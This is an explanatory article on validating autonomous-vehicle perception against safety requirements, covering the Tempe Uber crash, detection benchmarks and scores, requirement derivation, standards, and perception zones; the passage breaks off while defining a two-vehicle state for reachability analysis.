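# Validating the perception systems of autonomous vehicles against safety requirements

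## What a perception system reports and how it is usually scored

The perception system of an autonomous vehicle is the set of sensors and software that turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the vehicle's surroundings. Engineers call the vehicle under test the ego vehicle. Its planner, the software that chooses its path and speed, uses this description, so errors in the description can cause driving errors. Validating a perception system means gathering evidence that its errors are rare enough, or harmless enough, for the whole vehicle to meet its safety requirements. Researchers have scored perception software on public driving data for more than a decade, but they designed the scores to compare algorithms, and it is hard to infer from a good score that a vehicle is safe.

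### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test vehicle driving itself with software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the approach from the vehicle's logs in its *Highway Accident Report*. The radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. At the hardest braking Uber allowed the software to use, a car at that speed stops in roughly 30 metres once the brakes are fully on.

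| Seconds before impact | Label in the software | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other (unknown object) | static |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
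| 1.5 | other | static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time it changed her label, it discarded her tracking history, the earlier positions it used to predict where she was heading. Although she was walking steadily across the road, it therefore kept treating her as a new object that was either standing still or staying in its own lane. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do because of concerns about false alarms, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

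Perception was only part of the failure. The safety operator had been streaming a television show on a phone, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told investigators that the new version would have identified the pedestrian and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This estimate came from Uber, whose engineers by then knew the crash in detail.

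### From sensors to an object list

Most automated vehicles are arranged much like the Uber car. Their sensors produce images, laser returns and radar echoes. Perception algorithms, usually machine-learned, find objects in these signals, combine the data from different sensors and track each object over time. The result is a world model, typically a list of road users with the position, size, heading, velocity and class of each. Other software then predicts where each object will go, and the planner picks a path that keeps clear of them.

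*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) sorts possible errors in the object list into three kinds of uncertainty. State uncertainty concerns the numbers in an entry, such as a velocity estimate that is too low. Existence uncertainty concerns whether the listed objects match the ones actually present. Perception can miss a real object (a false negative) or report a ghost object that does not exist (a false positive). Classification uncertainty concerns the label, as when a pedestrian is listed as a cyclist.

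In the Tempe crash, the software listed the woman as an object almost from the start but mislabeled her throughout. Because of the rule about tracking history, the wrong label also made her estimated velocity wrong. One kind of error can cause another, and how severe the effect is depends on the software that uses the object list.

### Matching reports to reference objects

Scoring an object list requires reference data, the best available record of what was there. Many people call it ground truth, though Hoss and colleagues reserve that term for a perfect description of the world, which no measurement provides. In public datasets, the reference usually consists of boxes that human annotators drew around objects in the recorded data.

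Two such datasets have shaped the field. KITTI, from Karlsruhe, came out in 2012. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong et al., 2025) describes it as the first large multi-sensor driving dataset with 3D object labels. KITTI's benchmark page, cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, lists 7,481 training images and 7,518 test images, with 80,256 labelled objects in total. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti et al., 2019) introduced a larger and more varied successor of the same name. It has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, with data from six cameras, five radars and a lidar. Annotators labelled two instants per second, known as keyframes.

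Scoring software pairs each reported object with the closest reference object and rejects pairs that are too far apart. KITTI measures closeness by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. KITTI counts a car as found if the IoU is at least 0.7, and a pedestrian or cyclist if it is at least 0.5.

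This rule penalises the same position error more heavily on small objects. If a pedestrian's box, seen from above, is 0.7 metres square and a detector places it 35 centimetres to one side, the IoU is one third and the detection fails. If the box of a car 4.5 metres long is shifted lengthwise by the same 35 centimetres, the IoU is 0.86 and the detection passes. Caesar and colleagues found that overlap matching gave small objects such as pedestrians and bicycles a score of zero, which made it impossible to rank detectors on them. They instead match by the distance between box centres on the ground, and repeat the matching with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres.

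Matching by centre distance ignores the direction of the error. With a 2-metre limit, a car reported 1.9 metres nearer than it is matches as well as one reported 1.9 metres farther away, although only the second error makes a collision more likely. Later researchers have proposed matching rules that treat the two errors differently.

nuScenes also matches detections to labelled objects separately for each class. A pedestrian classified as a vehicle therefore counts as both a missed pedestrian and a false vehicle detection. Any keyframe from the Tempe crash in which the software classified the pedestrian as a vehicle would be scored this way.

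### Precision, recall and the summary scores

Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. Suppose a scene contains four pedestrians and a detector reports five, each with a confidence value. Precision and recall can be calculated after each report, starting with the most confident.

| Confidence | Matches a real pedestrian? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
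|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | no (ghost) | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | no (ghost) | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Keeping only reports scored above 0.75 eliminates false detections but misses two people, while keeping every report misses one person and produces two false detections. Uber's one-second braking delay was a response to the same trade-off at a later stage of processing.

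Average precision (AP) summarizes the table as the area under the curve of precision against recall. Here each correct report adds a quarter of recall, so the area is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. The official nuScenes calculation also drops the parts of the curve where precision or recall is below 10%, which would change the figure somewhat. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average AP over the ten scored classes and four matching distances.

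The way AP is calculated can change the score considerably. KITTI used to sample the precision-recall curve at only 11 recall values, starting at zero. Simonelli and colleagues (2019) noticed in *Disentangling Monocular 3D Object Detection* that one confident, correct detection per difficulty level was therefore enough for an AP of about 9% (one eleventh), up to three times what some published methods had achieved. KITTI switched to 40 recall values in October 2019.

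The main nuScenes score, the nuScenes detection score (NDS), adds the quality of the matched boxes to mAP. It uses five average errors: translation in metres, scale, orientation in radians, velocity in metres per second, and attributes such as sitting or standing. The formula is

NDS = (1/10) × [5 × mAP + the sum over the five errors of (1 − min(1, error))].

Caesar and colleagues report an mAP of 30.5% for PointPillars, a lidar detector, with errors of 0.52, 0.29, 0.50, 0.32 and 0.37. The bracket comes to 1.525 + 3.00, so the NDS is 45.3%. MonoDIS, a camera detector, has almost the same mAP, 30.4%, but an NDS of only 38.4%. Much of the difference comes from velocity, for which MonoDIS has an average error of 1.55 m/s. Because the formula caps each error at 1, MonoDIS would have the same NDS if its velocity error were 15 m/s.

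### Why a high score is not a pass

Benchmarks exist to rank algorithms. Hoss and colleagues observe that the usual criterion is that a new algorithm should rank above the old ones, and that nearly all the established metrics measure average similarity to a reference dataset. The exception they note is PKL, a planner-based metric that nuScenes added in 2020. The top entry for cars on KITTI's 2D leaderboard has 98% average precision, but one cannot tell from that score how often a vehicle using the detector would hit something.

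AP weights every object in a class equally, whether or not it affects the car's next manoeuvre. A nuScenes keyframe contains an average of 20 vehicles and 7 pedestrians, on all sides of the car and sometimes 80 metres away. Most of them have no bearing on the next manoeuvre, because the recorded drives averaged 16 km/h, a speed from which a car stops within a few metres. In the example with four pedestrians, the AP is 0.69 whether the missed pedestrian is stepping off the kerb in front of the car or standing in a doorway 40 metres behind it.

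A failure like the one in Tempe would also have little effect on a benchmark score. The validation part of nuScenes has 6,019 keyframes and roughly 122,000 scored objects, according to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026). At two keyframes per second, the 5.6 seconds in Tempe would cover 11 keyframes. A detector that missed the woman in all 11 would lose well under a tenth of a percentage point of pedestrian recall.

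Irrelevant objects can also make a detector look worse than it is. PointPillars scored an AP of 1% on bicycles. When Caesar and colleagues counted only boxes on roads and sidewalks, the figure rose to 30%, probably because bicycles elsewhere tend to be parked and partly hidden. The benchmark gives no guidance on which figure a safety engineer should use.

Averaging over classes has a similar effect, because mAP gives traffic cones the same weight as pedestrians. PointPillars beats MonoDIS on pedestrians, 59.7% to 37.0%, but loses on traffic cones, 30.8% to 48.7%, and the two detectors have about the same mAP over all ten classes.

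The nuScenes detection benchmark does not score every object its annotators labelled. It drops classes with fewer than 10,000 annotations, including wheelchairs, strollers, animals and debris, and excludes any object without a single lidar or radar return. This is reasonable for comparing algorithms on the same recordings, but it is a serious gap for safety because a pedestrian with no lidar or radar returns does not count as a miss.

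Detection scores also depend on conditions. Caesar and colleagues found that mAP on the night-time part of the validation data was 36% lower than on the whole set for the lidar detector they tested, and 55% and 58% lower for the two camera detectors. Night scenes contain few objects and are harder to label, so the exact drops are uncertain. Only about one keyframe in nine was recorded at night, so most of the effect does not show in a single overall score.

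The scores have some value as safety evidence. Detecting objects is critical to preventing harm, and on that ground the NDS entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* claims that the metric "directly supports 'Safety'". Fong and colleagues cite a finding that NDS correlates better than mAP with how well a planner performs downstream. A detector with a very low NDS is very unlikely to be safe, but inferring safety from a high NDS would require a pass mark, and neither benchmark has one.

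### The four parts of a test

Hoss and colleagues adopt a definition of a test from an earlier survey of driver-assistance testing. Under this definition, every test has four parts. The criterion is the claim about the system that the test should settle, and the metric expresses that claim as a number. The scenario fixes the conditions, and the reference supplies the ideal result for comparison. In a nuScenes evaluation, the metric is NDS, the scenarios are the recorded scenes, the reference is the set of human-drawn boxes, and the criterion is a higher place on the leaderboard.

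A safety test based on the Tempe crash would need almost entirely different entries. The scenario might be a person wheeling a bicycle across an unmarked stretch of road at night while the car approaches at 45 mph. The reference would be the person's position over time, measured by equipment more accurate than the car's own. The metric could be how long before impact the object list first shows the person moving into the car's lane, and the criterion a minimum for that time. The minimum is hard to choose because it depends on the car's speed, brakes and planner.

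Hoss and colleagues searched the literature until autumn 2020 and concluded that safety-aware perception testing was still an open problem. Published methods could not yet demonstrate dependable perception for series-production vehicles that drive without a human fallback. Safety standards called for manufacturers to argue that their vehicles detect and respond to objects, but mostly left the design of perception tests to them. Researchers had no common format for describing perception scenarios, and the right source of reference data depended on the question. Setting test criteria was a more basic problem, because a perception system should deliver information of sufficient quality about every road user relevant to the driving task, and neither "sufficient" nor "relevant" is specific enough to test.

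## Writing a safety requirement that perception can pass or fail

Engineers make words like "sufficient" and "relevant" specific by starting from something that could go wrong with the whole vehicle. Under ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of automotive electronics, they list the hazards, rate the risk of each, and write a safety goal that would prevent it. Then they refine the goal step by step until every piece of hardware and software has its own requirements, which is the hard part for perception.

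### From a hazard to a distance and a miss rate

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, worked through one case. Their car drives itself on urban roads in the UK, in daylight, with a stereo camera that takes 30 images a second. The hazard is that it fails to stop for someone on a pedestrian crossing, so the requirement on the vehicle is "Ego shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing." From this they derived three requirements on the software that detects objects:

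- When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the software identifies pedestrians on or close to it.
- It misses no pedestrian in more than one frame in five.
- It places each pedestrian within 50 cm of their actual position.

The 50 metres is the best justified of the three numbers, but its calculation contains an error. The team assumed a top speed of 60 km/h and comfortable braking that takes off 20 km/h every second, and concluded that the car needs around 50 metres to stop. At that rate the car stops in three seconds and covers only 25 metres, because it slows down throughout. The requirement therefore leaves another 25 metres, or 1.5 seconds, to detect the pedestrian and decide to brake. However, the assumed braking rate of 5.6 m/s² is fairly hard. At a gentler 3 m/s² the car needs 46 metres to stop, which leaves almost no time to react.

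The one-in-five limit is based on the design of the next component, which ignores changes that last a single frame. The requirement does not specify the length of the sequence the limit applies to, and that length determines how strict the limit is. If it applies to any five consecutive frames, the software may never miss a pedestrian twice in a row. If it applies to a whole three-second approach, the software may miss 18 frames in a row, during which the car travels 10 metres. Formal logic, which a later section covers, removes this kind of ambiguity.

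The team justified the 50 cm limit only with its own assessment that this leaves a sufficient safety margin. It also assumes that anyone within a metre of the crossing intends to cross, and anyone farther away does not. The perception system could therefore place a person standing 80 cm from the crossing at 1.3 metres, within the permitted error, and the car would have no reason to stop.

Such numbers can also be calculated from a quantitative safety objective instead of being set by judgement. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) does this for a sign detector. It derives a rule that confirms a sign after at least six detections, and a required probability of detection between 0.82 and 0.91. A later section works through this kind of calculation.

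Since their detector is a neural network, Gauerhof and colleagues also wrote 14 requirements on the data and its labels. For example, the images must show the types of crossing found in the UK and pedestrians at a sufficient range of distances. Each labelled box must contain the whole pedestrian and be at most 10% larger than the smallest box that does. The box rule follows from the 50 cm limit, because if a label cuts off an outstretched arm, the detector's estimate can be within 50 cm of the label but farther than that from the arm.

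The team then checked JAAD, a public dataset of pedestrians filmed from cars in North America and Eastern Europe, against these requirements. It had no British crossings, no fog, no running pedestrians and no people with disabilities, and most of the pedestrians were much closer than 50 metres. The team also tested a network trained on JAAD. The network's log-average miss rate, the share of pedestrians missed averaged over a range of ghost-object rates, was 29% for pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels, which would include the more distant ones. These rates are high, but they can't be compared directly with the limit of one missed frame in five. The team left that test for later because it had no software for following pedestrians through a video, and it reported no test of the 50 cm limit.

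### What to perceive, and how well

*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) divides a perception requirement into two parts. The concept specification states what the system has to perceive. For example, it might define a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither riding nor in a vehicle, and list the attributes that matter for driving, such as pose, size, movement and activity. It should also list whatever makes pedestrians harder to perceive in the places where the car will drive, such as poor light, unusual clothing or a parked van in the way. The performance specification states at what range, with how much uncertainty and how quickly the system has to perceive these things. All three can vary with the driving situation.

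Gauerhof and colleagues' requirements mostly fit this scheme, with a range and two error limits, but they set no time limit. Their main requirement applies when the car is 50 metres away, so it does not cover a child who runs up to the crossing when the car is 30 metres away. A performance specification with a time limit would cover the child, for example by requiring detection within a set number of milliseconds of the child coming into view.

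The concept part of the requirement matters just as much. To keep the example simple, the team assumed that pedestrians cross only at the crossing, but the woman killed in Tempe was not near one. A detector can meet every number in a requirement and still be dangerous if the concept leaves out people who cross elsewhere.

Czarnecki and Salay prefer to set limits on uncertainty rather than accuracy, following measurement engineering, where the true value of a quantity is generally unknowable. A detector's score on a test set is then only one piece of evidence about how uncertain it will be on the road. They list seven sources of uncertainty, starting with vagueness in the concept the system must detect. This vagueness affects every later step, so people choose the wrong scenes to record and labellers disagree about what the scenes contain. Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues interviewed 19 people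 at five companies for *Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, and one described a similar problem. Annotators had to mark whether other vehicles were in the test car's lane, and were confused about what to do when the test car was itself changing lanes.

### Why rules cannot define a pedestrian

No known set of rules that a computer could check includes every pedestrian and excludes everything else. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) explains why. Suppose the rule is that anything with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing up, is a pedestrian. Anything that fits this description is very likely a pedestrian, so the rule is a good sufficient condition. But it leaves out a person in a wheelchair, a person with one arm, and a person whose head is behind a lamp post. A necessary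 condition, such as being under eight feet tall, also admits dogs and dustbins.

Another difficulty is the grounding problem. The rule defines "pedestrian" in terms of "leg", "arm" and "head", and nobody can define those terms for an array of pixels either.

Developers use machine learning for pedestrian detection because they cannot completely specify the task, but ISO 26262 assumes complete specifications. Salay and Czarnecki calculated what share of the standard's verification and testing methods remain usable, giving more weight to those it recommends more strongly. Without a specification, about half of each remain usable if engineers can understand how the software works internally. With a specification but software that nobody can interpret, nearly all the testing methods remain usable but only a quarter of the verification methods do. A neural network that detects pedestrians lacks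 a complete specification and cannot be interpreted.

Salay and Czarnecki argue that the training examples are not the specification, because a specification covers every possible input, including those nobody has recorded, whereas a training set is finite and tends to contain few of the rare cases that matter most for safety.

Their alternative is to specify as much as possible and use data requirements for the rest. A partial specification is a statement that must hold for all inputs, even though it does not determine the right answer for each one. The sufficient and necessary conditions above are examples. Another kind is the invariant, which says that a certain change to the input should not change the output. In symbols, F(g(I)) = F(I), where I is an image, F is the detector and g is the change, such as moving the picture one pixel to the right or adding snow. A partial specification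 can also describe the population, such as the distribution of pedestrians' heights, or context, such as that a human figure in a shop window is probably a mannequin.

Developers can use these invariants to generate test images, to penalise violations during training, and to check the detector's output while the car is driving. Barzamini, Rahimi and colleagues (2022) collected attributes commonly associated with pedestrians, such as having a wheelchair, and used the resulting partial specification to extend a dataset. The invariants don't set a pass mark for overall performance, because a detector could satisfy all of them by never reporting a pedestrian.

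A requirement that cannot be fully specified can sometimes be replaced with a broader one that can. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" cannot be fully specified, but Salay and Czarnecki think "detect obstacles within 10 metres" can, and it covers pedestrians too. They propose that developers use ordinary programming wherever a complete specification exists. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) had already recommended that the standard set different requirements depending on whether a function can be specified.

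The obstacle requirement is good enough for a car that only has to avoid hitting things, but Salay and Czarnecki point out that it fails if the car must choose which of two objects to hit. The Tempe crash suggests a more ordinary limit, because Uber's software would have done well on this requirement. It detected the woman but had trouble classifying her. Dropping the class from the requirement is safe only if no later part of the software depends on the class.

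### Requirements taken from human sight

An invariant needs a limit: a pedestrian detector should tolerate some frost on the lens, but nobody expects it to work when the frost hides everything. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, set the limit by degrading images until people began to fail and requiring the software to keep working up to that point.

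They first needed a scale for degradation that did not depend on the kind of damage. They used an existing algorithm that estimates how much visual information survives in a damaged image, and defined visual change as one minus that score. A visual change of 0 means no visible loss, and 1 means that no visual information is left. They then chose eight kinds of damage, including frost, blur, noise and changes in brightness, with 1,000 damaged images of each kind. About 2,000 online workers took part. Five of them judged each image, seeing it for a fifth of a second and then saying whether it contained a car.

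For frost, people's accuracy stayed at its normal level up to a visual change of 0.84. Their answers stayed consistent with the ones they gave for the clean images up to 0.91. This produces two requirements:

- The software's accuracy on images with frost up to 0.84 must be at least its accuracy on clean images.
- With frost up to 0.91, it must keep its original answers at least as often as it does for barely changed images.

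The consistency requirement needs no labels, so engineers can check it on any images they have.

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence, but this result makes the classifiers look worse than they are. ResNet50, a widely used network, classified 99.53% of clean images correctly and 99.08% of images with random noise. A model passed only if its drop in accuracy from clean to noisy images, plus 1.645 standard deviations of that drop, was zero or less. The standard deviation was 0.61 percentage points, so a model had to score a full percentage point higher on noisy images than on clean ones. ResNet50 would have failed even with a perfect score on the noisy images. Some of the other failures reflected a real loss of accuracy. One network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny low-resolution pictures, fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the researchers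 changed the contrast.

The requirements also compare a model only with itself. In an illustration by Hu and colleagues, ResNet50 classifies one of three images correctly before a change in brightness and one after it, which satisfies the accuracy requirement. So these requirements have to be used alongside an ordinary performance requirement. The thresholds don't transfer between cameras either. On the CIFAR-10 pictures, people's limit for frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84. A carmaker would have to repeat the experiment with images like those from its own cameras, although this would cost little compared with labelling a training set.

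Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared 21 models with 7,718 participants on 14 kinds of image corruption in a larger study, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*. No model matched human accuracy over the full range of corruption, and the gap was widest for blur. Extra training narrowed the gap. For one kind of blur, it raised a ResNet-50's score from 0.64 to 0.83 on an index where 1 means the model is at least as good as people at every level of corruption.

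When noise pushed the visual change above about 0.85, though, three of the best models recognised objects that the participants could not. People responded similarly to four types of noise, but the networks did not. If a machine fails under different conditions from people, the point at which people fail may not be the right point to stop testing it.

There are other reasons to doubt that human vision is the right standard. A driver watches the road continuously, whereas the participants had a fifth of a second, so the human limit in these experiments may be too lenient. A car may also have sensors that people lack. The radar in the Tempe car could detect the woman in the dark, but a requirement based on what people can see in a photograph would neither count that detection nor require it. Most importantly, the safety goal requires the car to stop even for a pedestrian whom no human could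 have seen. If neither the camera nor any other sensor can find the pedestrian, the car should be going slower.

The human limit still works well as a minimum for cameras. It replaces an arbitrary choice of test conditions with a measured one, and a company would find it hard to defend a car that missed a pedestrian whom anyone could see at a glance. Requirements for performance beyond that limit have to be based on the hazard.

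### What the standards ask for

Safety standards differ in how much they ask of perception. Hoss and colleagues went through the main ones as they stood in early 2021.

| Document | What it asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, on malfunctions of electronics and software | Hazard analysis, safety goals, and software requirements refined from them | How to specify and verify software that learned its task from examples |
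| ISO/PAS 21448, on hazards that arise with nothing broken | A search for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, such as bad weather or poor reflections, and an assessment of their effects | The design of the perception tests, and what more is needed when the driver is not supervising |
| UL 4600 (voting version), on autonomous products | A safety case, with at least the rates of missed and ghost objects as evidence that perception is good enough | How to run the tests, and what rates are good enough |
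| UN regulation on automated lane keeping on highways | A minimum field of view, and the ability to notice when something shortens it | The exact test conditions, which an independent technical service chooses |

The UN regulation comes closest to a requirement that perception can pass or fail. Some of its tests place small targets, such as pedestrians and motorcycles, near the edges of the required field of view. It can be this specific because it covers one function on one type of road.

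In 2022, ISO published ISO 21448, a full standard on hazards that occur without a malfunction, to replace its provisional document. In December 2024 it published ISO/PAS 8800, which addresses the gap ISO 26262 left on artificial intelligence in road vehicles. In interviews that Habibullah and colleagues held between December 2021 and April 2022, one participant had mentioned ISO/PAS 8800 as a forthcoming standard.

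In those interviews, one engineer complained that ISO 26262 requires a product to always be correct and has no place for statistical claims, when even ordinary electronics are not always correct. Another said that engineers who are not safety specialists struggle to see what the older standards mean for their daily work.

### Requirements inside perception teams

Habibullah and colleagues found that 17 of their 19 interviewees talked about breaking requirements down into smaller ones. The early steps seem manageable. One engineer could work out from a requirement on a driving function roughly how accurate perception had to be, but not how precisely annotators should draw their boxes. That precision depends on how the software works, and details get lost as the requirement passes from one team to the next. Gauerhof and colleagues took the same step when they went from a 50 cm limit to a 10%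 margin on boxes, but they were a small group working on a single paper. In industry, the people at either end of that step may work for different firms.

Other interviewees had given up on the approach. One said that nobody could capture the behaviour of an autonomous vehicle by starting with requirements and breaking them down, and preferred to start with a rough set and refine it through road tests. Another wondered whether finding 99% of the bounding boxes was enough, and how to weigh missed objects against false detections. Customers sometimes set precise accuracy targets that no one could have met on the data they supplied.

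Requirements also conflict. Interviewees in Saeeda and Abraham's *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (2026) usually described compromising for the sake of safety, by limiting the car's speed or the conditions in which it would drive itself. One machine-learning engineer described a looser approach, in which a new version of the software may get worse at one thing if it improves at another that may matter more. That is a reasonable way to develop a product, but a safety requirement is supposed to rule it out. A detector that has become worse at finding pedestrians should fail, no matter how much better it has become at finding trucks.

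Saeeda and Abraham studied how requirements go stale by interviewing 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025. They use the term "requirements debt" for requirements that teams have let become outdated, incomplete or inconsistent. Retraining changes what a model does while the document describing it stays the same. A new sensor has a different range, so teams must recalibrate the software that combines the sensors, but they may postpone this. Safety tests that used to be common across Europe now vary by country, so companies maintain several versions of the same requirements. One engineer said that the same analysis gives different scores as the tools for risk analysis change.

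These mechanisms are plausible, but the evidence for them is a set of quotations that the researchers sorted into themes. The researchers did not count how many requirements were out of date or trace a failure on the road to one that was. The two studies are also not entirely independent, because both come from Gothenburg and recruited mainly from the Swedish car industry.

Suppose the manufacturer in the pedestrian crossing example later allows the car to drive at 80 km/h. At the same braking rate, the braking distance rises from 25 to 44 metres, so a detector that sees pedestrians at 50 metres leaves about a quarter of a second to react instead of 1.5 seconds. The detector still passes its test because the requirement is 50 metres regardless of speed. Saeeda and Abraham recommend that companies keep a register of checks they have yet to repeat, and record which requirement, dataset and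 version of the model belong together. This would catch the problem at the crossing only if someone also recorded the speed used to derive the 50 metres.

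## Deciding which objects must be perceived

The 50 metres in the pedestrian crossing requirement is measured from a crossing. Most of the road has no such landmark, and the ego vehicle may have dozens of objects around it, so a test needs a rule for which objects perception must get right. The region this rule defines is called a perception zone, and its shape can depend on the vehicles' speeds and headings.

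*Interaction-Dynamics-Aware Perception Zones for Obstacle Detection Safety Evaluation* (Topan, Leung and colleagues, Nvidia, 2022) defines two properties of a good zone. A zone is complete if it contains every safety-critical object, meaning every object for which a perception error could lead to a breach of a stated safety requirement, and sound if it contains nothing else. The paper treats completeness as essential and soundness as desirable, because an incomplete zone leaves dangerous errors out of the test, while an unsound one only makes the test stricter than it needs to be. A test can still be too strict, however. A zone that covers everything within sensor range is complete, but no real detector could perform well throughout it.

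### Circles, safe distances and straight lines

The simplest zone is a circle of fixed radius around the ego vehicle. Benchmarks already use similar limits. *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (Mori, Storms and Peters, 2023) points out that nuScenes scores each class of object only up to a set distance, and that KITTI ignores objects that look too small in the image. A fixed circle takes no account of speed. A car that reacts in half a second and then brakes at 3.5 m/s² stops in 19 metres from 10 m/s (36 km/h) and in 144 metres from 30 m/s (108 km/h), so a 50-metre radius that is generous in town is far too short on a motorway.

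A better circle grows with the ego vehicle's stopping distance. Topan and colleagues use one as their baseline, with the radius

r = 0.5v + v²/(2 × 3.5) + √(L² + W²),

where v is the ego vehicle's speed and L and W are a vehicle's length and width, which they set at 4.5 and 2.5 metres. At 10 m/s the three terms are 5, 14.3 and 5.1 metres, so the radius is 24.4 metres.

This circle treats every other road user as stationary. Suppose an oncoming car is 50 metres away and also travelling at 10 m/s. In the 3.4 seconds the ego vehicle needs to stop, it covers 19 metres and the other car covers 34, so they collide even though the other car started well outside the circle. A car 20 metres ahead that is driving away at twice the ego vehicle's speed is inside the circle but harmless.

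Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) takes the other vehicle's movement into account. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed it at the driver-assistance company Mobileye as a set of rules for planners. They start from the fact that no car can guarantee to stay out of accidents, since a car with others on every side has no escape if one of them drives into it. RSS requires only that the car never cause an accident, which is their reading of the legal duty to take reasonable care. The best-known rule is a minimum distance to the car in front:

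d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B).

Here v is the ego vehicle's speed and v_f is the speed of the car in front. The ego vehicle takes ρ seconds to respond and might accelerate at a rate of up to a during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the car in front may brake at up to B. If d is negative, the required distance is zero.

With a response time of 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 3.5 and B = 8 m/s², the safe distance is 16 metres if both cars are travelling at 10 m/s. It rises to 23 metres if the car in front is stationary and falls to zero if that car is travelling at 20 m/s. RSS defines similar distances for oncoming vehicles and for vehicles side by side.

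*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to show that cars obeying the lengthwise rules do not collide. The proof does not determine the values of a, b and B, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted carmakers and regulators to agree on.

The proof also doesn't help if the car in front is missing from the object list. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025; first presented in 2020) therefore uses the RSS distances to test perception. The method predicts the positions of the ego vehicle and each object in the reference data over 1.1 times the time the ego vehicle needs to brake to a standstill. A missed object counts as safety-critical if the two ever come closer than the RSS distance in that period. This includes vehicles that ought to be waiting at a red light, because a driver might run it. To illustrate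 the method on a KITTI recording, Volk and colleagues had to raise the vehicles' speeds until it predicted a collision, which suggests that the rule would select few objects in ordinary driving data.

Another common approach assumes that every road user keeps its current speed and direction, and counts an object as critical if this leads to a collision. The usual measure is time-to-collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. If the ego vehicle is 8 metres behind a car travelling at the same speed, the closing speed is zero and the time-to-collision is infinite, yet if the car brakes hard, the ego vehicle will hit it. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) found 3,237 cases on nuScenes in which a detector lost an object that, by their estimate, could have required braking above 3 m/s². In 32%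 of these cases the time-to-collision was over 4 seconds, so a test with a 4-second threshold would have ignored them.

### The swerve that a braking rule misses

Topan and colleagues give the example of two vehicles on neighbouring paths. The vehicles never touch if both brake in a straight line, so a rule that considers only braking leaves the other vehicle out of the zone where objects must be perceived. But they collide if they steer towards each other.

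A vehicle can close the gap to another vehicle in the adjacent lane with little steering. With lanes 3.6 metres wide and vehicles 2.5 metres wide, that gap is 1.1 metres. In the simple car model that Topan and colleagues use, a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s with its front wheels turned by 10 degrees crosses it in about 0.6 seconds.

They present this as a flaw in the rule of Volk and colleagues, which they describe as checking whether two vehicles would collide if both braked to a stop. The description is a little unfair, because Volk and colleagues also check the RSS distance for vehicles side by side, which allows for some sideways drift. But RSS assumes each driver will correct the drift within a set response time, so it does not account for a driver who keeps turning, perhaps because he has fallen asleep or has not seen the ego vehicle.

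### Every collision that physics allows

In reachability analysis, engineers work out every position that each vehicle could reach within its physical limits, instead of predicting its movement. They count an object as critical if any combination of movements ends in a collision. Topan and colleagues built their zone this way, using a method from control theory called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. They call the zone interaction-aware because it covers every way each vehicle might respond to the other.

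One example requirement concerns ghost objects. Perception must not report a nonexistent vehicle if this could make the ego vehicle brake harder than 3.5 m/s² after a reaction delay of 0.5 seconds, because a driver behind might then run into the ego vehicle.

To turn this into a zone, they assume that the ego vehicle takes half a second to react and then brakes at exactly 3.5 m/s² until it stops. If the vehicle cannot touch the ghost during this time, however either of them moves, the planner does not need to brake harder and the ghost is harmless. Otherwise, the ghost is safety-critical.

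#### The state of two vehicles

The joint state z describes the situation with five numbers: the other vehicle's position relative to the ego vehicle (x metres ahead and y metres to the side), the angle ψ between their headings, and their speeds v_E and v_C. The subscript C stands for "contender", the paper's name for the other vehicle. Describing the two vehicles separately would take eight numbers, but where they are on the road doesn't affect whether they collide.

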